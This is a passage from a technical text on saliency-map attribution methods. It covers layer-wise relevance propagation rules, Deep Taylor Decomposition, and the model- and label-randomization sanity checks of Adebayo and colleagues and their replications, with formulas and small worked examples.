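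Under the z+ rule, all relevance has the same sign as the logit. If the logit is negative, the whole map is negative, even where the input supports the class. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) warn about this reversal in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* and note that the z+ rule was rediscovered under the name Excitation Backprop.

LRP-γ lies between LRP-0 and the z+ rule. It increases the positive weights by a factor of $1+\gamma$ before sharing:

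$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j\,(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k}+\gamma w_{j'k}^+)}R_k$$

This form assumes that the $a_j$ are not negative, as after a ReLU. Negative contributions still count, but less as $\gamma$ grows. At $\gamma=0$ the rule is LRP-0, and *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) gives the z+ rule as the limit for large $\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$, $h_1$ receives a relevance of 4 from logit A and $h_2$ receives −1, and the pixels end up with about 1.52 and 1.48. A tutorial from TU Berlin covers LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ with a single formula, which makes it easy to switch between them in code.

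| Rule in every layer | Map for logit A | Map for logit B | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 3) | (6, −3) | −0.45 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (1.52, 1.48) | (3.90, −0.90) | 0.54 |
| z+ rule | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 0.89 |

All six maps add up to 3, so they can't be distinguished by checking conservation. The rules differ in how much their maps depend on the class. The maps for A and B become more alike as a rule gives less weight to negative contributions. In a deep network with many z+ layers in a row, the maps can lose nearly all their dependence on the class.

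### One name for different methods

A result reported for "LRP" is therefore hard to interpret unless the rule is stated. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 is a gradient method with the same strengths and faults as Gradient × Input, including the noise. The z+ rule is a modified backpropagation method with nearly the opposite faults. If one paper reports that LRP passes the randomization test and another reports that it fails, they may have tested different rules.

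Kohlbrenner and colleagues show both kinds of fault in maps computed for VGG-16 on a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. LRP-0 gave a map full of fine speckle. The z+ rule gave a clean map, but it marked much the same areas whether the target was the dog or the cat. They attribute this to the rule giving more relevance to features that excite long chains of neurons, which are similar whatever class the backward pass starts from. Even LRP-0 did not visibly separate the two animals in this picture, although its formula keeps the evidence against a class.

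The difference between LRP-0 and LRP-ε is usually smaller. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a ReLU network predicted the behaviour of the Lorenz-63 system, three equations known for their chaotic solutions. LRP-ε with a fairly large $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 in every layer gave importance scores similar to those from Gradient × Input but smoother.

### Rules for the pixel layer

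The lowest layer needs its own rule because pixels, unlike ReLU outputs, can be negative after the usual preprocessing, and a value of zero may just mean average brightness. LRP-0 and the z+ rule assign no relevance to a pixel whose value is zero, so like Gradient × Input, they cannot highlight the black ball.

The bounded-input rule, also called the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule, uses the lowest value $l_i$ and the highest value $h_i$ that a pixel can take:

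$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}-l_iw_{ij}^+-h_iw_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}\big(x_{i'}w_{i'j}-l_{i'}w_{i'j}^+-h_{i'}w_{i'j}^-\big)}R_j$$

If the weight is positive, the numerator is $(x_i-l_i)\,w_{ij}$, which measures how far the pixel is above its minimum. If the weight is negative, the numerator is $(x_i-h_i)\,w_{ij}$, which measures how far the pixel is below its maximum, so a pixel with a negative weight can still receive relevance for being dark. Both numerators are positive or zero, so a neuron never passes a pixel relevance of the opposite sign to its own.

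Suppose the pixels in the small network range from 0 to 4. For $h_2$, whose weights are 2 and −1, the bounded-input rule's numerators are 2 · 2 = 4 for pixel 1 and (1 − 4) · (−1) = 3 for pixel 2. Under the z+ rule, pixel 2 got no relevance from $h_2$ because it reduced the sum. The bounded-input rule gives it 3/7 of the relevance of $h_2$, since a brighter pixel would have reduced the sum further. Using this rule for the last step changes the z+ map for B from (3, 0) to about (1.71, 1.29).

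A cruder option is the flat rule, which splits a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, ignoring their values and weights. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small patch, so the rule spreads its relevance evenly over that patch. In a fully connected layer, it would spread each neuron's relevance evenly over all the layer's inputs, making the map uninformative.

### Composite LRP

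Early work applied one rule throughout the network. Composite LRP uses several, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the recipe that researchers had settled on by 2019:

- in the fully connected layers near the output, LRP-ε with a very small $\varepsilon$, or LRP-0;
- in the convolutional layers, LRP-αβ, usually with $\alpha=1$ or $\alpha=2$;
- at the pixels, the flat rule or the bounded-input rule.

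The z+ rule degrades class information when applied in the upper layers, and LRP-0 produces noise when applied through many layers. The recipe avoids both problems by using LRP-0 only in the top few layers. In the picture of the dog and the cat, the composite maps separated the animals. Using the flat rule in the lowest three convolutional layers made the maps coarser, and using it in all the convolutional layers left only a blurred region around the animal.

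By the proof above, if the fully connected layers use LRP-0, the relevance at the last convolutional layer is that layer's activations multiplied by the true derivative of the logit. This product contains the information about the class, and the rules in the earlier layers only spread it over the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM similarly gets its class information from the last convolutional layer and uses guided backpropagation to add pixel-level detail.

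Suppose we apply LRP-0 from the logit to the hidden neurons of the small network, and the z+ rule from there to the pixels. For A, $h_1$ has a relevance of 6, which the z+ rule divides into 4 for pixel 1 and 2 for pixel 2. $h_2$ has a relevance of −3, which all goes to pixel 1. The map for A is therefore (1, 2), and the same steps give (4, −1) for B. The cosine between the two maps is 0.22, which lies between the −0.45 for LRP-0 alone and the 0.89 for the z+ rule alone. Negative relevance can reach the pixels with this combination, but only if it arose in the upper layer.

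In 2019, Montavon and co-workers recommended a variant that replaces LRP-αβ with a more gradual sequence: LRP-0 in the top layers, LRP-ε in the middle, LRP-γ in the lower layers and the bounded-input rule at the pixels. LRP-ε filters out weak and contradictory contributions, and LRP-γ spreads relevance more evenly over each feature. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) also uses the name "composite LRP" for a mixture of LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ, so the name covers more than one method.

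The settings differ too. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied a composite to classifiers of tissue images and set $\varepsilon$ to 1 in the fully connected layer, whereas Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe values far below 1. *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses an evolutionary search, which varies the parameters and keeps the best versions. It optimizes for faithfulness, stability or sparseness, and these goals lead to visibly different maps. Such tuning can improve a map's score on the chosen measure, but that score is then no longer independent evidence for the method.

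### Pooling, batch normalization and skip connections

Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so any of the rules above applies to it. For max-pooling, implementations usually send all relevance to the input that supplied the maximum, which is also where backpropagation sends the gradient. Some instead treat max-pooling as average pooling in the backward pass, which spreads the relevance over the window and gives smoother maps.

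After training, batch normalization multiplies each neuron's sum by a constant $s$ and adds a constant $t$. A program can therefore merge it into the preceding layer without changing the network's outputs, by changing the weights from $w_{jk}$ to $s\,w_{jk}$ and the bias from $b_k$ to $s\,b_k+t$. Merging doesn't change the LRP-0 map, because LRP-0 is equivalent to Gradient × Input, which depends only on the function the network computes. Merging may change the map from the z+ rule, because when $s$ is negative, inputs that raise the sum lower the normalized value, and the rule then assigns relevance to different inputs.

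A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Addition is a linear operation with weights of 1, so LRP-0 divides relevance between the two routes in proportion to their values. If the skip connection carries 4 and the block adds −1, LRP-0 splits a relevance of 3 into 4 for the skip connection and −1 for the block. The z+ rule would send all 3 along the skip connection and none through the block. The method then adds the relevances from both routes where they meet at the block's input.

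Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the composite recipe on VGG-16 and CaffeNet, which have neither batch normalization nor skip connections. Their results are weak evidence of how well it works in residual networks, where implementers must choose how to handle these features in almost every block.

### Deep Taylor Decomposition

The rules look arbitrary so far, and several researchers have tried to derive them from a general principle. The obvious candidate is a Taylor expansion of the whole network around a root, meaning an image $\tilde x$ for which the logit is zero. Near the root, the logit is approximately

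$$S_c(x)\approx\sum_i(x_i-\tilde x_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c(\tilde x)}{\partial x_i}$$

and each term in the sum could serve as the relevance of one pixel. The trouble is to find a useful root. Bach and colleagues note that the closest one may look the same as the original image to a person, so that the difference explains nothing. In a ReLU network without biases, a nearly black copy of the image avoids this and leads back to Gradient × Input. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that such a copy is too far from the image and causes spurious negative relevance.

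Deep Taylor Decomposition, introduced in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), replaces the single expansion with one small expansion per neuron. Take an active neuron $k$ and write its relevance as $R_k=c_ka_k$, where $c_k$ is treated as a constant. Starting from the actual inputs $a_j$, move in some direction $v$ until the neuron's sum reaches zero. The root is then $\tilde a_j=a_j-t\,v_j$ for a suitable step length $t$. The first-order term for input $j$ is $c_k\,w_{jk}\,t\,v_j$, and the terms for all inputs add up to $R_k$. The share of input $j$ is therefore

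$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{v_jw_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}v_{j'}w_{j'k}}R_k$$

If biases are left aside, each direction produces one of the rules:

| Rule | Direction $v_j$ if $w_{jk}>0$ | Direction $v_j$ if $w_{jk}<0$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $a_j$ | $a_j$ |
| LRP-γ | $(1+\gamma)\,a_j$ | $a_j$ |
| z+ rule | $a_j$ | 0 |
| Bounded-input rule | $x_j-l_j$ | $x_j-h_j$ |

For $h_2$ in the small network, the z+ rule lowers only pixel 1 until the sum $2x_1-x_2$ reaches zero at (0.5, 1), so pixel 1 accounts for the entire change. LRP-0 shrinks both pixels together and reaches zero only at (0, 0), which is further from the image. The main argument for using the z+ rule in hidden layers and the bounded-input rule at the pixels is that they favor nearby roots with permissible values. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) treats Deep Taylor Decomposition and LRP-α1β0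 as identical in ReLU networks.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, found that this theory does not support the rules. They proved that if the roots stay constant when the input changes slightly, the decomposition reduces to Gradient × Input. If the roots may move with the input, the theory can justify any map, so it gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. In their experiments, the roots lay in different linear regions from the inputs, where the network has a different gradient and the expansion is not valid.

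Two of these difficulties appear even in the small network. On the way to the z+ root at (0.5, 1), pixel 1 becomes darker than pixel 2, which switches on $h_3$ and changes the gradient of both logits. The value of $c_k$ also varies, although the z+ rule relies on treating it as constant. For logit B, the rule assigns $h_2$ the whole logit as its relevance, which is $-h_1+2h_2$ near this image. The exact derivative of that relevance with respect to the pixels is (3, −3), the same as the gradient of the logit, but treating $c_k$ as constant gives (2, −1).

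The objections don't apply to LRP-0, which can be derived separately as Gradient × Input. Because of them, the other rules can't be said to have a firm mathematical basis, though they may still give useful maps. Bach and colleagues had called their formulas heuristic in 2015 and left open whether anyone could justify them analytically.

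## Experiments that randomize the model or swap the class

Theory does not single out one backward rule, so researchers have turned to experiments. Some change the network and check whether the map changes too. A map that explains what a classifier has learned should look different when the classifier has learned nothing, and when the backward pass starts from another class. Adebayo and colleagues designed the best-known tests of this kind, modelled on randomization tests in statistics, which compare a real result with one from scrambled data.

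The tests can only rule a method out. Every attribution method has invariances, which are changes to the network or the data that leave its maps the same. If the maps stay the same after a change that erases everything the network learned, nobody can use them to find errors in that network. Maps that do change meet a minimum requirement but may still be wrong.

### Replacing the weights

In cascading randomization, the experimenter replaces the weights of the top layer with random numbers, then randomizes each lower layer in turn until the whole network is random. After each step, the experimenter computes a new map and compares it with the map from the trained network. Single-layer randomization replaces the weights of one layer and keeps the trained weights in the others, which isolates how much the map depends on that layer.

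Adebayo and colleagues ran both versions on three kinds of network. The first was Inception v3, a deep ImageNet classifier whose five highest-scoring classes include the correct one for 93.9 per cent of test images. They randomized it in 17 steps, each of which replaced the filter weights, biases and batch-normalization constants in one block of layers. The other two were a small convolutional network (CNN) with two convolutional layers and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has only fully connected layers. Both classified either handwritten digits (MNIST) or small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). On the digits, the CNN was right for 99.2 per cent of test images and the MLP for 98.7 per cent. The researchers drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

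In the small network with two pixels, the first step of the cascade replaces the top-layer weights for logit A, (2, −1, 1), with random values, say (1, 1, −2). The hidden neurons keep their values of 3, 3 and 0 because the layer below has not changed, and the logit rises from 3 to 6.

| Method | Map, trained weights | Map, random top layer | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | 0 |
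| Guided Backpropagation | (2, 2) | (3, 0) | 0.71 |
| z+ rule | (2, 1) | (5, 1) | 0.96 |

Another draw would give other numbers, but the order of the three methods matches what the experiments found in real classifiers.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

The cosine is convenient for two pixels. For whole images, Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity. Two of them are versions of Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the pixels of each map by their values and then correlates the ranks:

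$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{cov}\big(R(A),R(B)\big)}{\sigma_{R(A)}\,\sigma_{R(B)}}$$

Here $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the ranks of the pixels in maps $A$ and $B$. The correlation is 1 if the pixels have the same order in both maps and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. One version ranks the values with their signs, and the other ranks their absolute values.

The third measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch. For one patch it is

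$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B)=m\cdot s,\qquad m=\frac{C_1+2\mu_A\mu_B}{C_1+\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2},\qquad s=\frac{C_2+2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

The factor $m$ compares the average values of the two patches, and $s$ compares their patterns. $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the values in a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two maps, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that depend on the range of possible values. The SSIM of two whole maps is the average over all patches, which were five pixels wide in this study.

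SSIM depends on scale, so researchers have to put the maps on a common scale before comparing them. If map B has half the values of map A everywhere, their rank correlation is 1, but each factor of the SSIM drops to about 0.8 and the product to 0.64. SSIM is also exactly 1 in any patch where both maps are zero, so two maps that are blank over most of the image can have a high SSIM even if they differ elsewhere.

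The fourth measure uses histograms of gradients (HOG). It divides each map into 16 × 16 pixel cells, records the strength and direction of the edges in each cell, and correlates the results. These gradients are changes in brightness within the map, not derivatives of the logit.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the Gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise to find out what counts as a high similarity value. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero. This gives a baseline for unrelated maps, but it does not show how similar two maps should be if a method responds correctly to a randomized network. Because noise scores near zero, a method whose maps were pure noise would get the best possible score, which later became an objection to the test.

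### Results for the randomized networks

The Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the cascade went down the network, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because, according to the paper, their maps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were randomized. Randomizing single layers led to the same verdicts.

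They also tried Guided Backpropagation on Inception v4, a related network they had trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. For one X-ray, they could hardly tell the trained network's map from the map of a network whose weights were all random. A doctor using such a map to check the trained network would have seen much the same picture if the network had never been trained.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness without using a classifier. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's output. Edges often coincide with the object, so a person can easily find such a map convincing.

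The conclusion that Grad-CAM passed is less secure than it sounds, because its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed about as high as that of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which both failed. The conclusion therefore depends on other evidence, such as the visible change in the maps. A likely reason for the high SSIM is that Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, which leaves large, smooth areas where two maps can agree trivially.

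For Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, the results depended on whether the attributions kept their signs. In both methods' maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still recognizable after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized. The maps also still resembled the originals according to SSIM, the HOG measure and the rank correlation of absolute values. But when the signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

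An example with four pixels is enough to reproduce the effect. Every derivative in it is 1 or −1, and randomization changes only some of the signs.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input, trained network | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient × Input, random network | −4 | −3 | 2 | 1 |

The rank correlation between the two maps is −0.2 with signs and 1 without them, because their absolute values are the same. The resemblance in the absolute values comes from the image, which is a factor in both products. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying a fixed image by random vectors in place of gradients. The image's structure dominated the products, especially for images with many zeros.

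Whether these two methods pass therefore depends on how people display and read the maps. Showing only absolute values hides most of what changed. The change is visible when positive and negative values have different colours, although viewers may still notice the outline of the bird first.

### Training on permuted labels

The second test randomizes the training labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a handwritten 3 might be labeled 7, and then trained the CNN and the MLP until each assigned the shuffled label to more than 95 per cent of the training images. A network can do this only by memorizing individual images, and these networks did no better than guessing on new ones. Finally, they compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels, using the same test images.

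If a CT scan classifier were trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, its maps could not show any real relation between scan and diagnosis. If a method produced the same maps for a properly trained classifier, they would be useless for studying that relation.

The Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps changed and became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation's maps also changed visibly, but for a handwritten 0 they still assigned positive values to most of the digit. In the maps from Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, the signs changed but the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps, which come from a memorizing network, for legitimate explanations.

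This is weaker evidence against Guided Backpropagation than the cascade provides, since its maps did respond to the labels. The test is also hard to judge by eye. An MNIST image contains little except the strokes of one digit, so any map that follows them looks plausible, whatever the network has learned.

### A bug in the original experiment

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, repeated the cascade and got different maps for Guided Backpropagation. They traced the difference to a bug in the earlier code that had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical for the layers closest to the pixels. The original claim that these maps never change, even when the whole network is random, was therefore too strong.

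Guided Backpropagation still fails when the upper layers are randomized. When Sixt and colleagues randomized only the last layer of VGG-16, the maps stayed identical. This layer turns the network's features into 1,000 logits, so randomizing its weights makes the classifier's answers worthless. They conclude that a method that ignores the last layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully. The maps also stayed similar when some of the convolutional layers were randomized as well.

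In the corrected results, Guided Backpropagation depends on the lower layers but hardly at all on the upper ones. This casts doubt on the striking bone X-ray result, which came from a network with random weights in every layer. Sixt and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, so it is unclear how much of the resemblance would remain with a corrected program.

The result for Guided Grad-CAM also looks odd in hindsight. Its map is the product of a Guided Backpropagation map and a Grad-CAM map, and according to the 2018 account, the Grad-CAM map did change. The product should therefore have changed too, at least in which region it highlighted. The similarity measures may have mainly reflected the fine detail within that region, and the bug may have added to the resemblance.

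### Explaining another class

Sixt and colleagues extended the randomization test to a larger group of modified backpropagation methods, including several forms of LRP. They computed maps for 200 ImageNet validation images using VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. They also used a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

Besides randomizing weights, they introduced the random-logit test, which leaves the trained network intact. It computes one map for the correct class of an image and another for a randomly chosen class, then measures the SSIM between the two maps. The two backward passes differ only in which logit they start from. With 1,000 classes to choose from, the random class usually has little to do with the image, so the evidence for it should differ from the evidence for the correct class.

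The SSIM was very close to 1 for the z+ rule and related methods, including Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop, so these methods gave practically the same map whichever class they were meant to explain. For the other methods, including LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. DeepLIFT is a backpropagation method that compares the network's activations on the image with its activations on a reference image, such as a blurred copy, and traces the difference in the logit back to the pixels.

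The z+ rule can fail almost completely to distinguish between classes. Sixt and colleagues used it with VGG-16 to explain the same image twice, once for the class "Persian cat" and once for "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1, the absolute differences came to only 0.000371. A user could not have told from the maps which class each one explained.

The cascade on VGG-16 split the methods in the same way, with an SSIM near 1 for one group even after some convolutional layers had become random, and ResNet-50 gave the same two groups. Besides Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule, Sixt and colleagues name these methods as failing:

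- the deconvnet;
- RectGrad, a variant of Guided Backpropagation that sets all but the largest signals to zero (the top 2 per cent survived in this experiment);
- PatternAttribution, which multiplies the weights in the backward pass by patterns estimated from the data.

Under the z+ rule, all relevance has the same sign as the logit, so randomizing the last layer can flip the whole map from positive to negative without changing its shape. Sixt and colleagues therefore computed SSIM both with and without inverting the map, and reported the higher value. Otherwise, a change in the logit's sign alone could have made the z+ rule seem sensitive to the weights. With Gradient × Input, randomization changes some signs and not others, which produces a new pattern.

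The random-logit test also avoids a difficulty of the cascade because it uses only the trained network. Nobody would use a network with random upper layers, and a critic can doubt whether its maps are evidence about a trained one. The results of the random-logit test agree with the user study by Selvaraju and colleagues, in which people shown Guided Backpropagation maps did no better than guessing.

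However, the test doesn't set a standard for how different two maps should be. Maps with an SSIM of 0.8 are still considerably similar, and some similarity may be correct, since the same object can count for one class and against another. The gap between the methods with an SSIM near 1 and those between 0.4 and 0.8 shows that the first group ignores the class, but not which method in the second group is best.

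Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why few people had noticed the problem. No one knows the true map for a real image, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange explanation. Standard datasets such as MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet mostly show one kind of object per picture, so a map that marks the object looks right for the correct class. The insensitivity may also do little harm in some uses, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where small local features can be enough to predict the disease and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

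### Composite and mixed-sign LRP

LRP-α2β1 keeps the negative contributions, but Sixt and colleagues found that it still lost most information about the upper layers. With $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$, the maps on VGG-16 depended more on the upper layers but were also noisier. On ResNet-50, even this setting lost much of the information.

They also tested composite LRP, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones, for $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=2$. Randomizing the weights of VGG-16 changed the maps, but mostly in brightness. Some regions became stronger and others weaker, while the detail within them stayed the same. With this composite, the upper layers thus determine roughly where relevance goes but not which details stand out there.

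On ResNet-50, the composite did not remove the problem. This network has a single fully connected layer, so the composite applies LRP-0 only to that layer and LRP-αβ to all the others. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had tested the composite on networks with several fully connected layers, and these results suggest that its sensitivity to the class does not extend to residual networks.

### Replications

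Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, looked more closely at the methods whose result depends on the signs. Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. They ran the cascade on an Inception network with and without this multiplication, repeating each step with ten random draws. Without the multiplication, the SSIM was about half as high, and the maps looked random from the third step onward. The signed rank correlation fell to nearly zero for both versions once the last layer was randomized.

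This supports the view that much of the visual resemblance comes from the image. The test on permuted MNIST labels also supports it, because the digit was visible in the full Integrated Gradients map but almost vanished from the average gradient alone. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also computed several other methods without the multiplication, including DeepLIFT, and found that every method that leaves the gradient rule intact was sensitive to the weights. They list Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that fail.

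In the same paper, Kokhlikyan and colleagues drew the random weights using Xavier initialization, a standard method for setting a network's starting weights. They suspect that it made the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. Part of the change in a gradient map may therefore come from this noise, and another initialization method could produce a different amount of it.

They repeated the cascade on BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive from negative sentences. Integrated Gradients passed with or without the multiplication, because the typical similarity between the maps was close to zero. BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum over that list. Positive and negative values tend to cancel in the sum, so the input has little effect on the final map. The difficulty with Integrated Gradients is therefore partly due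 to the use of images, where neighbouring values form shapes that people recognize.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) is the largest replication on images. It tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided Backpropagation again did poorly compared with Gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, and so did LRP. Several of the researchers had introduced LRP in 2015, so they had no obvious interest in a poor result for it.

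EfficientNet-B0 uses the SiLU activation, for which Guided Backpropagation is ambiguously defined, so the result for this network may depend on the implementation. The other two networks use ReLUs.

Binder and colleagues also changed how the maps are put on a common scale. Adebayo and colleagues had used the largest absolute value, which can vary a lot between maps because it depends on a single pixel. Binder and colleagues divided each map by the square root of its mean squared value. The mean squared value of every map is then 1, and the mean squared difference between two maps has a simple interpretation:

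$$E[(A-B)^2]=E[A^2]+E[B^2]-2E[AB]=2-2E[AB]$$

The difference is 0 for identical maps and 2 for unrelated maps whose values average to zero. Gradient and Integrated Gradients scored close to 2, so their maps for a randomized network had almost nothing in common with their maps for the original. Noise would also score close to 2, which is why Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check but object to ranking methods by their scores.

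They also cite a 2018 reply by Sundararajan and Taly, published shortly after the test became known. It showed that Integrated Gradients passes the cascade if the comparison keeps the signs, which agrees with the signed rank correlations in the original study. The replications agree that Guided Backpropagation fails in the upper layers and that whether Integrated Gradients passes depends on the measure.

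### What the 2018 study tested on LRP

Adebayo and colleagues do not include LRP in their list of methods that pass or fail, although later papers often cite them for a verdict on it. They tested one LRP rule, LRP-ε, and a figure in their appendix shows the cascade for it and DeepLIFT on MNIST, with and without absolute values. They draw no conclusion from this figure in the text. Elsewhere they group LRP-ε with the methods that approximate Gradient × Input.

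From that grouping, we can predict that LRP-ε will pass and fail in the same cases as Gradient × Input wherever the two are equal. Similarity will be low when the comparison keeps the signs and much higher when it ignores them.

In their 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey say that LRP-ε passes the randomization test and cite only the 2018 study. This is plausible for signed maps, but the study does not report it. Sixt and colleagues provide stronger evidence, reporting that LRP-0 passed on ImageNet classifiers. The taxonomy also cites the 2018 study for a failure of the deconvnet, but that study does not describe the method, and the result comes from Sixt and colleagues.

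More seriously, Sarpong and Commey elsewhere mark LRP as a whole as passing, which contradicts the SSIM near 1 for the z+ rule. Sixt and colleagues make the opposite generalization by listing LRP among the methods that fail, although they count LRP-0 as a gradient method outside that group.

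## Theory that puts the fault in the method

In the randomization experiments, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule hardly depended on the upper layers of the network. Three theories trace this to the backward rules. One holds that Guided Backpropagation rebuilds the input image, another that the z+ rule merges the maps of all classes into one, and a third that both methods pull the map towards the input. In all three the cause is the removal of negative terms, but they predict different things about which weight changes should alter the map.

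### Guided Backpropagation as image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, start from a very small convolutional network. It has three layers: the image, one convolutional layer with ReLUs, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. Each of its $N$ filters $w_i$ looks at image patches $y_j$ of $p$ numbers. The network is untrained, so all weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. If $V_{ij}$ is the weight from filter $i$ at position $j$ to the chosen logit, Guided Backpropagation sends the following signal to patch $j$:

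$$G_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_{ij}^+\;\mathbf 1[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\;w_i$$

With many filters, $G_j/N$ comes close to its expected value. The two sets of weights are independent, so the expected value is a product of two averages:

$$\frac{G_j}{N}\approx E[V^+]\cdot E\big[\mathbf 1[w\cdot y_j>0]\,w\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

The first average is positive because the rule has set the negative weights to zero. The second points in the direction of the patch because random filters are equally likely to point in any direction, and the ReLU keeps only those within 90 degrees of the patch. The components of these filters perpendicular to the patch cancel, leaving the component along it. Each patch therefore gets back a rescaled copy of itself, and the overlapping copies add up to the image if the patch vectors all have about the same length. The class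 affects the result only through $V$, and the average of $V^+$ is the same for every class.

The gradient keeps the negative values of $V$, so the first average is 0 and only random fluctuations remain. Nie and colleagues prove that the map is then approximately Gaussian noise. The deconvnet also returns noise in this network because it does not block inactive filters, so the second average runs over all directions and is 0.

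The effect is visible with only eight filters of length 1, in evenly spaced directions, applied to a patch with the values (1, 0). Four of the filters are active, at ±22.5° and ±67.5° from the patch. Suppose class A has a weight of 1 for the filters at 22.5° and −67.5° and a weight of −1 for those at −22.5° and 67.5°, while class B has the opposite weights.

| Method | Map for class A | Map for class B | Cosine with the patch |
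|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, −1.08) | (0, 1.08) | 0 for both |
| Guided Backpropagation | (1.31, −0.54) | (1.31, 0.54) | 0.92 for both |

The gradient maps for the two classes are exact opposites and are unrelated to the patch, whereas both Guided Backpropagation maps resemble the patch and would resemble it more closely with more filters.

The number of filters needed depends on their size. Ignoring some further factors, Nie and colleagues show that an error below $\epsilon$ requires at most about $p/\epsilon^2$ filters. A filter of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours has $p=27$, so an error of 0.1 needs a few thousand filters at most. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes the whole image as input. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels then gives $p=150{,}528$, and the bound rises to 15 million neurons. On this account, the pictures are clear because negative signals are removed and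 convolutional filters have a small field of view.

The experiments agree with this. Nie and colleagues computed maps for a photograph of a tabby cat with two untrained networks, a CNN with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels and a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons. Only Guided Backpropagation in the CNN produced a recognizable picture. In another comparison, a CNN with 64 filters gave a better picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons, even though the fully connected network had a much smaller image to recover. For 7 × 7 filters, the formula gives about 14,700 as the number needed to reach an error of 0.1, but 256 were enough to make the cat recognizable.

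### Deeper and trained networks

With max-pooling, the deconvnet also recovers the image. A pooling layer usually passes on a position where the filter was active, so sending the backward signal only to that position largely replaces the ReLU's block on inactive positions, which the deconvnet omits. The replacement is imperfect because a window can contain several active positions or none, and Nie and colleagues suspect that this causes the texture-like patterns in deconvnet maps. When they added max-pooling to the untrained CNN, the deconvnet produced a recognizable picture instead of noise.

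Adding layers changes this result little as long as the weights are random. The signal that reaches the lowest hidden layer is still approximately normal with mean 0, so it can replace $V$ in the argument above. In an untrained VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the fine detail of the photograph, while the gradient produced noise.

The proof does not cover trained networks, whose filters no longer point in all directions. Filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so a smooth patch of sky activates few or none of them and drops out of the map. Higher layers block more patches. The map therefore recovers only the parts of the image that the convolutional layers have not filtered out.

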